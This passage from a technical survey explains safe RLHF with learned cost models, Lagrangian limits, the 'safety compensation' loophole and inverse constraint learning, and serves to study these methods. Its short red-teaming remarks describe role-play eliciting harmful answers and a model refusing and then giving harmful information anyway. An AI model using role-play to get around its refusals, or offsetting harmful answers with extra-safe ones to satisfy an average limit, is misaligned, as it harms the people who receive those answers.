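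The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. A cost model trained on rankings alone could score every answer to one prompt below zero and every answer to another above it, but a cost limit needs a fixed zero point. A reward model has the same ambiguity, but it is harmless there because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best.

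The labels provide it. If annotators judged answer h more harmful than answer b, the loss for this pair is

−log σ( C(h) − C(b) ) − log σ( s_h C(h) ) − log σ( s_b C(b) ),

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the ranking loss. The other two are small when harmful answers have positive costs and safe answers have negative ones. Take a pair in which h is harmful and b is safe:

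| Cost of h | Cost of b | Ranking term | Label terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.13 | 4.02 | 4.15 |
| −4 | −6 | 0.13 | 4.02 | 4.15 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The ranking term is the same for the first three rows, but the label terms strongly favour the first. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as one more comparison, between the labelled answer and an imaginary answer with zero cost, exactly on the border between safe and harmful.

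This also lets us convert a cost into a probability. If the loss depended only on the harmfulness labels, a cost of −3 would mean a predicted chance of about 5 per cent that annotators would call the answer harmful. The conversion is approximate because the ranking term also affects the costs.

### Why labels alone are not enough

A classifier trained only on the labels would also have a zero point, but the labels don't distinguish between two harmful answers, even if one is a vague hint and the other a working recipe. The cost model learns from the rankings which answer is worse, so the policy can improve gradually.

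Dai and colleagues tested this by using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, and harmlessness improved much less. Ji and colleagues ran a similar test with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. They trained each version from Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA-7B model that had learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples, and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with Alpaca's. The table shows how often the trained model won:

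| Source of the cost | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings and labels | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Highest of the 14 probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Average of the 14 probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |

Averaging can hide harm that only one classifier detects. If that classifier is certain of harm and the other 13 find none, the highest probability is 1 but the average is only 0.07. This test also changed the scale of the cost, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 while the cost model's output is unbounded. A raw classifier output is also unbounded, so that difference cannot explain Dai and colleagues' result.

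### Training against the limit

Each answer receives its reward and its cost at the last token. The cost return J_C is therefore the average cost of an answer, over the training prompts and the model's answers. Dai and colleagues trained the language model with PPO-Lagrangian, the method from Safety Gym, and estimated reward and cost advantages separately. The multiplier rises and falls as in the delivery problem, except that the update changes its logarithm, which keeps the multiplier above zero. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third.

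The prompts are the start states of this problem, so the mix of prompts is part of the constraint. Suppose a model's answers have an average cost of −5 on ordinary prompts and +5 on dangerous ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0, which exceeds a limit of −3. If 80 per cent are ordinary, the average is −3 and the same model meets the limit. Dai and colleagues changed the mix at each round, partly because the model had learned to handle most of the earlier dangerous prompts.

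### Three rounds with Alpaca-7B

In each round, the researchers collected three to six answers per prompt, had annotators judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round on, they also tried to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) and added the successful prompts to the training set. Role-play drew out harmful answers in some cases, and in others the model refused a question but then gave harmful information anyway. The three rounds produced the models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

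Annotators judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3 scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, it would win about 89 per cent of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness. A model that refused everything would be unlikely to gain so much in helpfulness.

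The evaluation prompts came from three sources: prompts written for the 14 categories, open datasets, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The 2.45 per cent rate was therefore measured on prompts chosen largely to provoke harmful responses, some of them similar to training prompts. It is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use or under new kinds of attack.

Over the three rounds, the model also benefited from new answers, new labels, new reward and cost models, and the red-team prompts, so the fall from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent does not measure the effect of the constraint alone. Another algorithm might have improved a great deal with the same additions.

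The reward and cost models had the following accuracy on test data:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model, safe or harmful | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

The last row falls by about ten points after the first round, possibly because the improved model produced fewer obviously harmful answers and more borderline ones. In the third round, the cost model put about one answer in seven on the wrong side of zero. Training can make such errors worse, as it can with learned cost critics, by favouring harmful answers whose cost the cost model underestimates. This is why it matters that people, rather than the cost model, counted the harmful answers in the evaluation.

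### Separate judgements and one combined judgement

In another comparison using the first-round answers, Dai and colleagues asked annotators for a single overall preference between answers and trained a model on these preferences with ordinary RLHF. The model became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. Both methods used first-round answers, so later data and red-teaming can't explain the difference. But the methods differed in annotation, use of a cost model and training algorithm, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered most.

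Annotators agreed with one another on 69.00 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 66.53 per cent of safety judgements, but on only 61.65 per cent of combined ones. In quality checks, the researchers agreed with at least 90 per cent of the separate judgements and with fewer than 80 per cent of the combined ones.

Even the separate figures are modest, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time. In the larger *BeaverTails* dataset, Ji and colleagues report agreement of 62.39 per cent for helpfulness and 60.91 per cent for harmlessness, about the same as for the combined judgement here. The datasets differ, but these figures make the benefit of asking separate questions seem less certain. The *BeaverTails* annotators agreed on whether an answer was safe or harmful 81.68 per cent of the time. They agreed more often on which side of the limit an answer fell than on how to rank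 two answers, which is encouraging for a method that depends on a limit.

### Seven fixed penalties

Dai and colleagues also trained models on a fixed combination, R − νC, with weights ν of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting models with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

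This looks like the delivery problem again, but RLHF has a KL penalty, which removes the van's sudden switch from always fast to always slow. Suppose the van also pays a KL penalty, with weight 1, for departing from an even split between the routes. With a fixed penalty w on the fast route, the best probability of taking it is now

p = σ(4 − w).

This falls smoothly from 0.98 at w = 0 to 0.5 at w = 4 and reaches the permitted 0.3 at w = 4.85, so a fixed penalty of 4.85 gives exactly the policy that the limit requires.

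Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove a general version. Each weight on cost has a formula for the best policy, and raising the weight never raises that policy's average cost. In theory, some fixed weight should therefore do as well as the adjusted multiplier if the reward and cost models stay the same. The right weight may lie between two of the seven values, and changing the weight during training may also help the model learn, as it seems to have helped the simulated ant. The multiplier's clearest advantage is that it searches for the right weight within a single training run.

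GPT-4 may also judge this trade-off poorly. Chittepu and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver reward and cost models. A judge that partly merges the two qualities will not measure a trade-off between them well. Dai and colleagues used a different judge and different instructions, and its judgements of the three Beaver models were close to people's, so the problem may have been smaller there.

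### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the average. The two constraints are very different. If 90 per cent of answers have a cost of −1 and 10 per cent have a cost of +5, the average is

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4,

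so the model meets a limit of 0 although one answer in ten is clearly harmful.

This offsetting is worse than in Safety Gym because the learned cost can be negative. A limit of zero would forbid every unsafe step in Safety Gym, but here it forbids no particular answer. If the model lowered the cost of its safe answers from −1 to −8, it could give harmful answers with a cost of +5 up to 61 per cent of the time and still meet the limit, although the safer answers would not help the people who received the harmful ones.

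A stricter limit on average cost does not solve the problem either. The original mixture fails a limit of −3, but a mixture with 90 per cent of answers at −4 and 10 per cent at +5 averages −3.1 and passes. A limit on the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of answers, as in the previous section, would reject both mixtures.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and propose an algorithm, RePO, to prevent it. RePO replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so a safe answer counts as zero however low its cost is. The mixture of −1 and +5 then averages 0.5 and violates the constraint. During training, all answers affect the policy through their reward, but only harmful ones also affect it through their cost.

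When no cost is negative, a limit of zero again bans any cost at all. The weight on cost can then only rise, as in the delivery problem with a limit of zero, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

They compared the two methods on models that started from Alpaca-7B:

| Model | Average cost | Answers with cost at most 0 | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
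| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

Safe RLHF's average cost is far below both limits used in its training, yet more than 9 per cent of its answers have a positive cost. RePO reduces this share to about 4 per cent and has a slightly higher average reward. The difference is larger with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, where 76.74 per cent of answers are within the limit under Safe RLHF and 91.46 per cent under RePO.

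The first two columns use a Beaver cost model, and RePO trained against the same model, so they may overstate its performance. The GPT-4 column is more independent and mostly covers other prompts. RePO still leads in that column, but more than a quarter of its answers are unsafe. RePO also depends more heavily on the zero point than Safe RLHF does. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a cost of −0.1, RePO applies no penalty, whereas Safe RLHF would still favour an answer with a lower cost.

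### A safety test on separate data

An average measured on a sample can also fall below the limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this by splitting the data in two. The algorithm trains a candidate model on one part and uses the other to calculate an upper bound on the true average, which holds with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

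Suppose such a test bounds the average cost and is applied to the mixture of −1 and +5, whose costs have a standard deviation of 1.8. With 50 test answers that average −0.4, a simple 95 per cent upper bound is about +0.02, and the model fails. With 1,000 answers and the same average, the bound is about −0.31, and the model passes. The test guards against having too little data, but with enough data the model passes despite its harmful answers.

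*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also points out that an algorithm of this kind can certify the model it returns but can't regulate a model that someone else has already trained.

### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's full distribution of costs with that of a reference model. At every cost level, the share of answers above that level must be no larger for the new model than for the reference model. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance. A weighted version controls a family of risk measures that includes CVaR, so the designer can put more emphasis on the worst answers.

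This condition rejects the mixture of −1 and +5 if only 5 per cent of the reference model's answers have a cost above 4. But if the reference model gives harmful answers half the time, as Alpaca-7B did on the evaluation prompts, the mixture may well pass. The designer has to find a reference model whose harm is acceptable, instead of relying on an average.

### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to a fixed penalty but charge it only on the excess over the limit:

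J(π) − λ max( J_C(π) − d, 0 )

This works for the van, even without a KL penalty. With λ = 5, the objective rises by 4 per unit of p up to p = 0.3 and then falls by 1 per unit, so its only maximum is at p = 0.3, the best feasible policy. Any λ above 4 gives the same result. The earlier fixed penalty failed because it applied to every fast trip, including those the limit allowed.

For language models, Pandit and colleagues prove that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of the reward. Their proof assumes that the best feasible policy has a non-negative average reward. If that average can be negative, the same guarantee holds if λ is at least 2R_max/ε. In practice, a penalty of 30 kept all the tested answers in the safe region but made many of them much less helpful, so the designer still has to choose λ carefully.

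Pandit and colleagues still apply the limit to the average cost because they expected a limit on every answer's cost to make training brittle. Their cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, so safe answers can't build up large negative costs. The average can still be low when some answers have high costs. For example, if 90 per cent of answers score 0.05 and 10 per cent score 0.95, the average is only 0.14.

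Their cost model learns from 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe and uses no rankings. They argue that rankings can push a safe answer's cost above zero, because five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels. In their example, one safe answer has a fixed cost of −0.9, and the comparisons push the cost of another, slightly less safe answer to about +0.1. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes the labels of both answers in each comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. With one label term per comparison, the second answer in the example has a cost of −0.45, which correctly classes it as safe.

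The experimental evidence for a misplaced zero is stronger. On 1,000 prompts, the Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 of Safe RLHF's own answers as safe. The new cost model rated 786 as safe, and human experts agreed in 714 cases. The old model therefore rated as unsafe at least 620 answers that experts considered safe. Pandit and colleagues blame sensitivity to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", which often appear in refusals. A misplaced zero for these prompts could have the same effect even if the model ranked answers well. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 90.58 per cent that Peng and colleagues found with a Beaver cost model on different prompts.

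People compared the new method with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the new method won about 54 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 59 per cent for harmlessness. Since the cost model and the training objective both changed, these figures don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

### Choosing the weight without retraining

LARA, the 2026 method with the formula for the best policy, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the program picks the one with the highest R − λC. Chittepu and colleagues set λ using a small set of calibration prompts. Average cost can't rise as λ rises, so a binary search finds the smallest λ that meets the cost limit.

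They describe the cost model in their own tests as trained on harmfulness rankings. If it had no other training signal, adding a constant to all the costs for one prompt would not change which answer is chosen at a given λ. But it would change the average cost that the search compares with the limit, and so could change λ, which is why even a method that only picks between answers to the same prompt needs a zero point.

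On 1,024 *BeaverTails* prompts with Llama-3.2-3B, LARA had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't retrain the model. Safe RLHF, by then three years old, did better still, both by the Beaver models' scores and by GPT-4o-mini's ratings. The result doesn't answer the objection that a limit on average cost can still allow harmful answers.

### Use in deployed models

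The Peking University group's code and data are public, as are the Beaver reward and cost models, so many later methods use them for comparison. The Beaver models were research models for single exchanges, not long conversations. Dai and colleagues recommend additional checks before and after the model answers.

According to Dai and colleagues, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's published work describe using safety-related prompts in RLHF. Ji and colleagues add that OpenAI also used rule-based reward models for GPT-4. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as a case where developers adjust the weights between objectives by hand. These descriptions show that companies train for safety as well as helpfulness, but not whether any deployed model was trained under an explicit cost limit with an adjusted multiplier.

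## Inferring a cost that nobody wrote down

Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on people's judgements because no formula can recognise harmful text. Many rules for robots and vehicles are just as hard to write down. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Liu, Luo and colleagues note that human drivers keep a larger distance from trucks and slow down on crowded roads. Few drivers could give the exact distances and speeds. In control tasks, though, people can demonstrate what they want in addition to judging it.

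| What a person supplies | How it becomes a cost |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Behaviour that earns more reward but that experts avoid gets a cost |
| Comparisons between trajectories | A model gives the worse trajectory a higher total cost |
| Safe or unsafe labels | A model puts unsafe trajectories above the limit and safe ones below it |
| Interventions | The steps just before a person takes control get a cost |
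| A rule in words | A programmer or a language model turns the rule into a test of each step |

In every case, the constrained algorithm still trains on a number for each step, as if a designer had written the cost function.

A cost inferred from interventions comes too late if it is assigned only to the moment of intervention. If a safety driver takes a second to react in a test car travelling at 20 m/s, the car covers 20 m between the moment she notices the danger and the moment she brakes. The cost also reflects her opinion of the danger. A nervous safety driver produces a higher cost than a relaxed one for the same driving, and one who looks away produces none.

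A rule such as "don't drive too close to pedestrians" leaves someone to pick a distance, decide whether cyclists count, and set how often the car may break the rule. "Never" suggests a limit of zero, but "rarely" doesn't give a number. If a language model makes these choices, any misreading of the rule becomes an error in the cost. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) combines preferences with justifications. A justification can identify the part of a trajectory that someone objected to, which a preference alone can't do.

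### Inferring a ban from what experts avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint from expert demonstrations, usually assuming that the expert's reward is known. It looks for behaviour that would earn more reward than the expert's and assumes that the expert had a reason to avoid it.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a cartoon. The shortest way to a goal crosses a lower bridge, but a lion is standing on it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. The simulator doesn't contain the lion, so an agent trained there on reward alone takes the lower bridge.

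Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that an expert usually picks high-reward trajectories but sometimes picks worse ones:

P(trajectory) = e^R / Z

Each permitted trajectory is assumed to have probability e^R/Z, where R is its reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted trajectories. Banning some trajectories makes Z smaller and the remaining ones more likely. The best ban is the one that makes the demonstrations most likely without forbidding any of them.

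Suppose the lower bridge has a reward of 4, the upper bridge 2 and a long detour −1, and the expert takes the upper bridge on all five observed trips:

| Banned | Chance of the upper bridge on one trip | Chance of all five trips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 0.002% |
| Detour | 12% | 0.002% |
| Lower bridge | 95% | 78% |
| Lower bridge and detour | 100% | 100% |

Banning the lower bridge explains almost all of the expert's behaviour. Banning the detour as well gives a perfect fit, but the expert had little reason to take the detour anyway. If we only maximised the likelihood, we would ban everything the expert didn't do.

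Scobee and Sastry therefore add one ban at a time, choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. They stop when the next ban would reduce the KL divergence between the observed and predicted trajectories by no more than a threshold. With their usual threshold of 0.1, the algorithm would ban the lower bridge and stop, because banning the detour reduces the divergence by only about 0.05. They also prove that these bans remove at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best set of the same size.

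The first test used a simulated 9-by-9 grid in which shorter paths earned more reward. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly found forbidden squares, a forbidden action and a forbidden type of terrain. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred bans could fit the data closely even though many were false.

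In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had already estimated the reward from walks through the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle in the centre, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three free squares as forbidden.

The method depends on every demonstration obeying the rule. If one expert crosses the lower bridge once, the algorithm can no longer ban it, even if a thousand others avoided it.

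### A neural network in place of a list of bans

A list of bans is impractical for a robot with continuous positions and joint angles. Anwar and colleagues replace it with a neural network, ζ(s, a), whose output is near 1 for a permitted action and near 0 for a forbidden one. The cost is 1 − ζ(s, a). Training repeats two steps:

1. Train a policy to maximise the known reward while keeping the current learned cost under a very small limit. This step uses PPO and a Lagrange multiplier.
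2. Compare the policy's trajectories with the expert's. Raise ζ where the expert goes and lower it where only the policy goes.

If both visit a state equally often, the two adjustments cancel. Another term in the training objective favours values of ζ near 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. Because ζ never reaches 1, every action has some cost, so the cost limit can't be zero.

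Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, a four-legged ant and a two-legged "half-cheetah". Both can run backwards more easily than forwards, but the constraint forbade moving further back than x = −3. Agents trained with the learned costs performed as well as the experts, as did agents trained with log ζ added to the reward as a penalty. A simple classifier that separated the expert's steps from an ordinary agent's did much worse.

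In a third test, an agent was supposed to drive round a track and collect 3 points from each marked tile. Without a constraint, it exploited the reward by moving on and off the same tile, which earned more. The expert drove round the track as intended, and the inferred cost stopped the agent from moving back and forth.

Later work keeps the same two alternating steps. For example, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses them to learn a barrier function that engineers would otherwise write by hand.

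### The 2022 benchmark

Liu and colleagues compared four methods on five simulated robots and a highway task built from recordings of real traffic. Nobody knows the exact rules that real drivers follow, so the researchers could not use the recordings to check whether an inferred rule was correct. Instead, they wrote the constraints themselves, trained expert agents on them with PPO-Lagrangian, and hid the constraints from the inference methods.

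The table shows how often the resulting policies broke the true constraint in 100 test runs. "Maximum entropy" is Scobee and Sastry's approach, as extended by Anwar and colleagues. "Variational" is Liu and colleagues' new method, which learns a range of plausible constraints instead of one.

| Task | Reward penalty | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
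| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed at most 40 m/s | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, gap at least 20 m | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

These constraints are simple, each with a single threshold on position, speed or distance. Even so, every method had a violation rate of at least 39 per cent on both the pendulum and the swimmer. The reward penalty had the fewest violations on the highway, but its average reward was −19.3 for the speed constraint and −17.0 for the gap constraint, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for the variational method.

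In another test, random actions added to the half-cheetah demonstrations made 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the trajectories break the constraint. Violations by the trained policies rose significantly. The maximum-entropy method performed best but still got much worse at 80 per cent. Real demonstrations are likely to contain some violations, so this sensitivity is a serious weakness.

### Comparisons and safety labels for robots

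Demonstrations require an expert who can do the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses judgements of existing trajectories instead. Each item in the data contains two trajectories, a label identifying the one with the lower cost, and a label for each trajectory marking it as safe or unsafe.

A small neural network assigns a cost to every step, and the discounted sum of these costs is the trajectory's learned cost, Ĉ. The network learns from both kinds of label in the same way as the Safe RLHF cost model. The safety labels again fix the zero point, so the learned limit is 0 whatever the true limit was. Suppose the true limit is 20 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode. Without discounting, a learned cost of 0.98 for each unsafe step and −0.02 for each safe one gives the same limit, because the costs in an episode with exactly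 20 unsafe steps add up to zero.

Li and colleagues argue that this model tends to underestimate the average cost, because a robot that hits one obstacle often goes on to hit others, so a few trajectories have extremely high costs. If 90 per cent of trajectories have a true cost of 10 and 10 per cent have a cost of 150, the average is 24, which breaks a limit of 20. A cost model could rank and label every trajectory correctly by scoring the first group −1 and the second +3, but the average score would be −0.6, so the policy would appear to be within the limit.

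Their remedy is a "dead zone", δ, which changes the safety term of the loss for an unsafe trajectory from −log σ( Ĉ ) to

−log σ( Ĉ − δ ).

When δ = 1 and a trajectory's learned cost is 0.5, training pushes that cost up about 65 per cent harder than before. A second new term encourages a wider spread in the model's costs, which gives the policy a clearer learning signal.

The dead zone makes the cost model more cautious, but it can't recover information that the labels don't contain. If the costly trajectories in the example had a true cost of 60 instead of 150, every comparison and safety label would be the same, but the average cost would be 15 and the policy would be feasible. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone increases the learned cost of unsafe trajectories, and they call this a heavier tail. Raising all those costs by the same amount would also meet their definition of a heavier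 tail, so the proof doesn't show that the distribution of learned costs has the right shape.

### Training and results

The cost model first trains on 18,000 labelled queries. PPO-Lagrangian then trains the policy on the learned cost, and another 2,000 queries about the policy's own trajectories keep the model up to date. During this stage, the algorithm adjusts δ so that the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share. Matching the shares can't distinguish the two versions of the example above, because 10 per cent of trajectories are unsafe in both.

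The table gives the return and true cost on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. PPO-Lagrangian has access to the true cost. The plain preference method is Safe RLHF's cost learning adapted to robots, and RLSF is the algorithm from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*.

| Task (limit) | PPO-Lagrangian | Li and colleagues | RLSF | Plain preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619, 4.8 | 2,367, 4.7 | 2,084, 3.3 | 2,494, 5.6 |
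| Walker2d (5) | 3,057, 4.9 | 2,659, 4.6 | 2,415, 3.7 | 2,807, 4.9 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876, 5.0 | 5,247, 4.9 | 4,816, 4.1 | 5,948, 5.9 |
| Goal (20) | 23.5, 20.7 | 23.4, 18.5 | 5.8, 8.2 | 24.3, 27.0 |
| Push (35) | 4.8, 36.2 | 3.2, 34.9 | 1.1, 20.1 | 4.1, 41.9 |
| Button (40) | 9.0, 38.3 | 8.7, 37.5 | −2.0, 4.3 | 9.0, 50.8 |

On average, the new method stayed within all six cost limits. Training on plain preferences led to costs above the limit on five of the six tasks, but on Walker2d it met the limit and gave a higher reward than the new method. RLSF was far too cautious on the navigation tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to its use of labels for whole trajectories, which makes its cost model overestimate costs.

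The size of the dead zone, δ, had a large effect on the true cost. On Goal, the true cost was 28.1 with δ = 0, 27.5 with δ = 0.1, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2. Only the last two meet the limit of 20. Meanwhile, the cost model's accuracy at classifying trajectories rose only from 84 to 88 per cent, so accuracy would be a poor guide to choosing δ. The researchers could check each setting against the true cost, which is unavailable in a real application.

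In the robot tasks, a program rather than people used the true cost and limit to label trajectories produced by a PPO-Lagrangian agent. The results therefore show that the method can reconstruct a known cost from perfect labels. On Goal, with errors in 10 per cent of the labels, the cost distribution learned by the new method was closer to the true one than the distribution learned from plain preferences (a distance of 36.8 against 60.1). With 30 per cent errors, it was slightly further away (82.8 against 79.6).

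Human labels could easily contain that many errors. If two annotators each make independent errors on 27 per cent of comparisons, they agree about 61 per cent of the time, the rate Ji and colleagues found for harmlessness rankings in *BeaverTails*. Robot trajectories may be easier to judge than text, but that needs testing with people.

Li and colleagues did use human labels in a small language-model experiment, with the Safe RLHF dataset and a model of about one billion parameters. According to an AI judge, their model won 82.1 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness, against 76.5 per cent for Safe RLHF. The two were about equally helpful.

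### What a driver's choices can reveal

Suppose an observer has no labels and only sees a van driver take the better-paid route on about 30 per cent of days. The fast route pays 10 and the slow route 6, as before. Several explanations fit:

| Explanation | Fast trips now | Fast trips if the fast route pays 2 more |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 for a fast trip, limit of 0.3 | 30% | 30% |
| Cost of 2 for a fast trip, limit of 0.6 | 30% | 30% |
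| No limit, and the driver likes both routes equally | 30% by chance | 100% |
| A ban on the fast route from Monday to Friday | 29% | 29% |

The first two rows describe the same constraint, because multiplying the cost and the limit by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are feasible. No data can distinguish the two rows, and the scale matters only if the designer later adds this cost to another one under a shared limit.

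The driver may instead be indifferent between the routes, disliking the traffic on the fast one enough to cancel out the extra pay of 4. An agent trained to obey a 30 per cent limit would then give up money for no reason. Raising the extra pay can separate these explanations, because an indifferent driver would switch to the fast route every day. Testing for the weekday ban requires the date of each trip.

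Scobee and Sastry's method can't find the 30 per cent limit. The driver has used both routes, so the method can't ban either and infers no constraint. An agent trained on the result would take the fast route every day. Anwar and colleagues also restrict their method to outright bans.

Fitting a reward instead of a constraint doesn't always rule out unsafe policies. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some problems, every reward that explains the expert's behaviour also makes an unsafe policy optimal. The van example is one of these problems, for the same reason that a fixed penalty failed there.

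They also prove that a single penalty may not explain the behaviour of two experts who share a limit. In the van example, a limit of 0.3 explains two drivers who are paid differently for the fast route, but no single penalty does, because the break-even penalty changes with the pay.

Even with the right constraint, the number of observed days limits how precisely the driver's true rate of fast trips can be estimated. After 100 days with 30 fast trips, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 39 per cent.

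### If the assumed reward is wrong

Suppose the van driver has to pay a toll of 5 on the fast route, but the researcher doesn't know this. The driver earns 5 on the fast route after the toll and 6 on the slow one, so he always takes the slow one. A method that assumes rewards of 10 and 6 will infer a ban that doesn't exist. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the researcher wrongly believes there is a toll, the driver's slow trips look like ordinary profit-seeking, and the method misses a real ban on driving past the school.

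The walking experiment suggests one solution, which is to estimate the reward in a setting without the constraint. This works only if such a setting exists and people want the same things there.

Lindner and colleagues avoid the problem by not using the reward. Their algorithm, CoCoRL, assumes only that every demonstration is safe. A policy's cost is linear in its visit frequencies, so any mixture of safe policies is also safe. If one driver never takes the fast route and another takes it 30 per cent of the time, every rate from 0 to 30 per cent is safe. The algorithm expresses the boundaries of the set of mixtures as costs and limits, which an ordinary constrained algorithm can then use.

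With exact visit frequencies, this guarantees safety even if the drivers earn less reward than they could. But the agent may also earn less reward than it safely could. If the true limit is 50 per cent but no driver goes above 30, the agent won't either. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set would be safe in every case that fits the demonstrations. In tests on grid worlds and a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned safe behaviour, while methods based on fitting a reward often performed poorly and learned unsafe policies.

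Inferring the reward and the constraint together is harder. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an active constraint hides part of the expert's reward. Under a limit of 0.3, a driver goes fast 30 per cent of the time whether the fast route's reward is higher by 4 or by 40.

Comparisons can also mix reward with harm if people state only an overall preference. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) objects that existing methods need someone to separate the task from safety in advance, through either a known reward or separate labels. Its method uses preferences that combine an unknown number of objectives.

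### Harms that never appear in the data

The missed diagonal move in the grid world shows that demonstrations can fail to reveal a real ban. An expert who has no reason to do something gives no evidence about whether it is forbidden. If a later task rewards that move, the agent may use it. Similarly, if none of the labelled trajectories in a set of comparisons comes near a vase, the labels contain no information about vases.

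More varied tasks can help, because a driver who delivers only to the north of town never shows that a street in the south is closed. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) infers a constraint that explains expert behaviour across several tasks, and it gives guarantees on safety and performance even when the experts are not optimal. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) has the algorithm seek out the demonstrations that would be most informative about the unknown constraint. Both approaches depend on someone recognising which tasks might expose the missing harm.

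CoCoRL avoids any behaviour outside the range of the demonstrations. This protects against unknown harms but also rules out harmless behaviour that nobody demonstrated. It can't protect against harms that the features don't record. For example, if the data contain speed and position but not noise, a quiet van and a loud one look identical.

### Moving an inferred cost to a new task

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from Anwar and colleagues. They used the cost learned from the ant to train two other robots, an ant with two disabled legs and a point robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Both reached expert performance. With the costs from the classifier and the reward-penalty method, the robots never broke the constraint but earned less than an agent that ignored it, apparently because those costs banned too much. On the original ant, the reward-penalty method had looked as good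 as Anwar and colleagues' method.

The point robot and the ant have different joints, so the researchers retrained the cost for the point robot using only the ant's horizontal position. This limited the network's input to the part of the ant's behaviour that mattered. That was safe for a constraint on position, but a designer who doesn't know the constraint may leave out the input it depends on.

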